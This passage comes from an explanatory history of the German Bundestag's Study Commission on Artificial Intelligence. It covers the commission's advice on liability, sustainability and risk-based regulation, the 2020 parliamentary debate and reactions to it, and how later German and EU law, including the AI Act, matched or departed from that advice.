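Both commissions wanted authorities with existing expertise in their sector to do most of the supervision. An authority that approves medical devices, for instance, knows how devices fail and how those failures affect patients. But without common criteria, similar systems may face different rules in different sectors, and some uses may have no regulator.

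The compromise was loose enough for Lothar Schröder, a trade unionist, to count it as a success. He compared the commission's results with 21 demands of his union, ver.di, and considered 15 of them met. One of the 15 was a mandatory check for dangers before anyone uses an AI system. Counting this demand as met seems generous, since the commission wanted to restrict requirements to high-risk uses. Schröder had helped negotiate the text, and may have read it as favourably as possible to give unions something to quote to lawmakers.

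### Liability

The commission saw no urgent need for new liability rules specifically for AI. It pointed out that, depending on the use, civil law, product liability, equal treatment law, medical device rules or road traffic law already applied. In its view, the existing system could in principle ensure compensation for damage caused by AI. The Data Ethics Commission had wanted to update liability rules so that companies could be punished for bad decisions by algorithms that do the work of human employees.

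The Study Commission made its advice conditional on technical standards that would let people trace and prove what happens inside an AI system. Without them, someone with a valid claim might be unable to show that the system caused the damage. Yet the commission had itself described the behaviour of AI systems as often hard for people to follow. Its confidence in existing law therefore depended partly on standards that did not yet exist.

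### Sustainability

The chapter on the environment compares the savings AI could bring with the energy it uses. The commission cited a technology magazine's 2019 claim that training one very large neural network could cause more than 300 tonnes of CO₂ emissions. That was about five times what a car causes over its lifetime, and more than 30 times what a person in Germany causes in a year. The computers in a self-driving car needed around 2,500 watts, equal to 10 to 20 percent of the power used for driving.

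The commission hoped for large savings from AI, which might manage traffic more efficiently, help integrate renewable energy into the power grid and improve recycling, where pilot projects had already increased the share of reusable material. But it had no overall figure for these savings to compare with the costs. It recommended a systematic study of how much CO₂ AI could save in energy, industry, agriculture, housing and transport.

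The commission also wanted better data on AI's positive and negative effects on energy consumption, and transparency about the electricity and resources that AI technologies use over their life cycle. Other proposals included making better use of waste heat from data centres, teaching sustainable programming at universities, and setting binding rules for sustainable production and the recovery of raw materials.

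The commission suggested a "Sustainable AI" brand for applications that use little energy and few resources, combining environmental and industrial policy. The business group saw great potential in the brand, provided it had concrete, enforceable criteria. Data on energy use would be needed first, because without it customers could not tell whether a product deserved the label.

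## Reception and influence, 2020 to 2026

Bundestag President Wolfgang Schäuble received the final report on 28 October 2020. A photograph in the Bundestag's *Übergabe von Berichten* (2020) shows him with members of all six parliamentary groups and two of the experts, Stefan Heumann and Susanne Dehmel. Eight days later the Bundestag debated the report for an hour.

### The debate of 5 November 2020

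Daniela Kolbe, the commission's chair, opened by telling the specialists in each of the Bundestag's policy fields why they should read the report. She said health politicians would find concrete proposals for obtaining more data, and she called it required reading for economic politicians. According to the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 189. Sitzung* (2020), she asked parliament to carry out the recommendations together and quickly. Mario Brandenburg of the FDP said there were more than 230 of them.

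Most speakers praised the cooperation, but with reservations. Peter Felser said the AfD had voted for the report, but he called it the lowest common denominator. He also described Europe as a "digital colony" dependent on American and Chinese technology. Anna Christmann credited the Greens with the chapters on the climate and the coronavirus, and thought the report was more European in outlook than the government's own AI strategy. Brandenburg would have liked more optimism about the future.

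The debate also helps to explain why the CDU/CSU dissented on data. Nadine Schön said her group wanted to replace data minimisation, the GDPR principle that organisations should collect no more personal data than they need, with "data care". Elvan Korkmaz-Emre of the SPD said she was astonished by dissents that would delete this principle and the rule that ties data to the purpose for which they were collected. She did not name the CDU/CSU, but Schön had just taken a similar position. The coalition partners disagreed about this basic principle although both had approved a report that called for preserving the GDPR's balance.

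They also disagreed about risk. Schön opposed finely graded risk classes and wanted rules to depend on how people use a system. Korkmaz-Emre wanted several levels, and argued that an Instagram filter and an autonomous weapon need different treatment. She wanted lawmakers to work out the requirements gradually from evidence. Petra Sitte of Die Linke also wanted stricter rules for higher risks, and said the commission should have worked harder on the subject. Brandenburg compared Germany's calls for regulation in advance to coming last in a race and demanding a speed limit for everyone else.

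Sitte accused the majority of delaying public participation for at least a year and a half and said this must never happen again. Christmann agreed that the online consultation had come far too late, and Brandenburg also wished there had been more participation.

Four speakers from the CDU/CSU and the FDP criticised Die Linke for abstaining on the report. Hansjörg Durz of the CDU/CSU found the abstention incomprehensible after such intensive joint work, while Jessica Tatti of Die Linke called out that her group was not obliged to agree with everything. Daniela Kluckert of the FDP complained that the AfD, which had voted for the report, had not written a single line in the mobility group she chaired.

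No group had tabled a motion, so Schäuble closed the debate by saying that the Bundestag had taken note of the report. The Bundestag did not endorse any recommendation or set the government a deadline to respond.

### Industry, unions and the press

Bitkom (2020), whose own Susanne Dehmel had helped write the report, called it a reference work of lasting value. Bitkom's president, Achim Berg, wanted "data availability" to replace data minimisation and said that calls for a separate AI law went in completely the wrong direction. For companies' high-risk uses of AI, he wanted lawmakers to build on each sector's existing rules and authorities, which was close to the commission's compromise.

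The internet industry association eco (2020) was also worried about future laws, and its chair, Oliver Süme, warned against regulating too strictly in advance. It cited a study it had co-published, which estimated that nationwide use of AI could add about €488 billion to the German economy by 2025, or more than 13 percent of GDP.

Lothar Schröder was more satisfied and considered 15 of his union's 21 demands met. Schröder and Röspel list four others as partly met, including a legal right to lifelong training and a data protection law for employees. The two they list as not met are state-funded part-time work for people in training and protection for whistleblowers.

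Schröder scored how far the report agreed with the union, not whether anything had changed. For example, he marked as met the demand that AI create more jobs than it destroys, although no commission could ensure this. He also marked as met the demand for a ban on autonomous weapons. But in the plenary debate, Sitte objected that the commission had used the diplomatic term *Ächtung* (outlawing), which she considered far too vague, and she called for the government to demand an immediate ban.

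In *Nicht besonders clever*, an article for the weekly Jungle World, Hoffmann (2020) criticised the commission's work for lacking detail. The media group had suggested a possible digital tax without explaining how it would work. The commission had also failed to agree on an "algorithm TÜV", an SPD proposal for an inspectorate, named after Germany's technical testing bodies, that would have checked software for discrimination. Hoffmann exaggerated in writing that none of the project groups had developed concrete measures, since the mobility group's demands on Deutsche Bahn, for example, were quite specific.

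When the research committee discussed the report on 18 November, the FDP group complained that the word "risk" appeared twice as often as "opportunity", according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2021). The group also said that a PDF that was not machine-readable and had no accompanying website was of little use to start-ups. This second complaint has since become less important because language models can search and summarise long PDFs.

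### Documents that mention the commission

Others had already proposed much of what the commission recommended, so a law that matches a recommendation may have had another source. A document that mentions the commission is better evidence of influence, but it shows only awareness of the commission's work.

The most prominent example of the Study Commission's influence is the Bundestag's response to the European Commission's White Paper of February 2020, a discussion document on regulating AI. The governing groups drafted the response, *Zukunftstechnologie Künstliche Intelligenz als Erfolgsfaktor für ein starkes und innovatives Europa* (2020). The French version, *L'Intelligence artificielle de l'avenir en tant que clé de réussite* (2020), dates its adoption to 11 September. The Bundestag asked the government to take the Study Commission's results into account when updating the national AI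 strategy. It also wanted the recommendations of the Study Commission and the Data Ethics Commission to inform a review of whether the White Paper's two levels of risk were enough.

The Bundestag had asked ministers to use the commission's advice before the final report existed, when members could not yet read all of that advice. It made no further requests in November, when members could read the advice in full.

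One passage of the Bundestag's response may come from the commission's interim work. The passage calls for "clear rules of conduct for dominant platforms" and more legal certainty for companies that cooperate in the digital economy. The Greens used the same German wording to summarize the business group's proposals in a parliamentary question in spring 2020. But the wording in both texts may come from the Competition Law 4.0 Commission, another expert body, whose results the response also mentions.

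The update to the AI strategy was the best opportunity for the federal government (Bundesregierung) to use the report. In April 2020 the government had said that the reports of all relevant commissions would feed into the update. The cabinet adopted it in December (Bundesregierung, 2020), only five weeks after the handover, which left little time to work through 800 pages. But ministers had already had the first three groups' proposals for almost a year.

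The government does not seem to have followed one of the most practical recommendations, the business group's request for measurable indicators for each goal of the AI strategy. On the day the cabinet adopted the updated strategy, Bitkom (2020) complained that its many projects lacked clear targets for measuring success later. The government did increase planned AI spending from €3 billion to €5 billion, as the group's majority would have wished, but the coalition had already agreed to this in June 2020 as part of its economic response to the pandemic.

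The research committee took the report into account when it rejected an AfD motion for a central AI campus modelled on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The AfD had tabled the motion months before the report came out, and now said the commission's work had shown that Germany needed a much greater national effort to keep up with China and the United States. The CDU/CSU praised the commission for balancing responsibility and opportunity, and pointed out that the government's strategy had already set up competence centres.

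In the same meeting, the CDU/CSU suggested that the commission had influenced public opinion. It cited Bitkom surveys in which the share of people who saw AI as an opportunity rose from 48 percent in 2018 to 62 percent in 2020. Schön had been more careful in the plenary debate, where she said it would be presumptuous to give the commission all the credit. The commission probably deserved very little, since it had met mostly in private and opened its online platform only in spring 2020.

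### Laws that match its advice

Durz told the Bundestag in November 2020 that the coalition was already carrying out some of the recommendations. One of his examples was a reform of competition law, which took effect in January 2021 and lets the Federal Cartel Office prohibit certain practices by the largest digital companies. The cabinet had approved the bill in September 2020, before the commission handed over its final report, so the report cannot have prompted it.

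Durz's other example is better evidence of the commission's influence. He cited its finding that researchers could not properly study online debate because social networks did not give them enough data. He said the coalition would do everything it could to add a research clause to the Network Enforcement Act, Germany's law on illegal content on social networks. The Bundestag passed such a clause in 2021, giving researchers a right to information that included how platforms automatically detect content for removal. Others may also have wanted the clause, but in this case a member of the governing majority cited the commission before parliament acted. EU rules on digital services replaced most of the Act in 2024.

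Under another 2021 law, a works council that has to assess the introduction or use of AI no longer needs to prove that it requires an outside expert, whom the employer pays. The work group had recommended access to such experts, and Röspel listed stronger co-determination among the recommendations the SPD had secured. But the SPD also ran the labour ministry, which drafted the law, so the party could have pursued the same aim without the commission.

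The commission failed to agree on whistleblower protection, which Schröder marked as an unmet demand. Germany still passed a law protecting whistleblowers in 2023, because a 2019 EU directive required one.

### Regulation by risk

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, six months after the Study Commission handed over its report. The Act's basic idea of regulating AI by risk was older than that report. The European Commission's White Paper had already distinguished between high and low risk, and it mentioned the five risk levels that Germany's Data Ethics Commission had proposed. That body finished a year before the Study Commission, so officials in Brussels could consider its proposal while they were still choosing an approach.

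The final Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It imposes strict duties on high-risk uses, including software that selects job applicants or decides who receives public benefits. Chatbot providers must make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine. The Act imposes few or no new duties on most other systems.

The EU's AI Act fits the Study Commission's advice to limit requirements to high-risk uses and label chatbots. It also fits the CDU/CSU's principle that the use matters more than the technology, since the same program can be high-risk in one setting and not in another. But the Act lists high-risk uses in advance and covers the whole economy, which is closer to what the SPD, Die Linke and the Data Ethics Commission wanted. Bitkom had opposed a separate AI law of this kind.

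The bans took effect in February 2025. The main duties for high-risk systems were originally due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until August 2028 for some products. One reason was that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late. The mobility group had warned in 2020 that testing AI systems was an almost untouched field.

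Germany missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. In February 2026 the federal cabinet approved an implementing bill that gives the central role to the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy. Authorities that already supervise particular products would remain responsible for them. Both German commissions had wanted to use existing expertise in this way. The Network Agency would cover uses of AI that have no regulator of their own, a gap that the Study Commission's sector-by-sector approach had left open.

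### Liability

The Study Commission saw no urgent need for new liability rules specifically for AI. A few weeks earlier, the Bundestag had agreed that a complete overhaul was unnecessary, but wanted operators of high-risk systems to be liable for any damage the systems cause, even if nobody was at fault. German law already treats the keepers of vehicles and some animals this way. The Bundestag also saw a problem with product law, under which a product's safety depends on the time it came onto the market, because an AI system can change afterwards through updates or further learning.

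In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused a system's harmful output. The proposal did not include liability without fault. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

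The Study Commission's advice seemed to have prevailed, but the EU had meanwhile changed its general product liability rules. A revised directive of 2024 treats software as a product and takes account of changes after sale. A court may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law.

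The Study Commission was right that AI did not need its own liability law. However, it had relied on technical standards to help injured people prove what had happened inside a system. The EU eased the burden of proof without waiting for those standards.

### Social security

The Study Commission had recommended an expert commission on the future of social security for the 2021 to 2025 parliamentary term. As early as October 2020, Röspel described the result more loosely, as a "social and political discussion" about the future of the system.

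The recommendation appears to have had no direct result in that term. The government that took office in 2025 appointed expert commissions on the welfare state and on pensions. These dealt mainly with complicated benefits and an ageing population, whereas the work group had asked how to finance social insurance, which depends largely on contributions from wages, if machines do more of the work. That question became more pressing as AI improved.

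### From weak AI to general-purpose models

The commission's focus on weak AI left out systems that can do many different things without matching people in every respect. An early example was GPT-3, a language model that could translate, answer questions and write simple programs without separate training for each task. The American company OpenAI released it in mid-2020, a few months before the commission handed over its report.

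Others made the same mistake. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Two years before ChatGPT appeared, Hoffmann, who criticised the German commission for much else, wrote that a machine could not produce a clever commentary or a gripping piece of reportage. By late 2026, general-purpose models were doing research-level mathematics and completing software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more.

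General-purpose AI models are difficult to regulate by use, the approach that the commission and the CDU/CSU had recommended, because a company that releases one cannot know every purpose it will serve. The same model might write a poem or screen job applicants. EU lawmakers therefore added rules for the models themselves. Since August 2025, these rules have required developers to document how they built a model and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the largest models, identified under the AI Act mainly by the amount of computation used to train them, must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

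One risk named in the Act's preamble is losing control of a model that does not act as people intend, a subject missing from the Study Commission's research list. In its response to the White Paper, the Bundestag was sceptical of a central European authority for AI and preferred closer cooperation between existing regulators, but the EU gave supervision of general-purpose models to a new AI Office within the European Commission.
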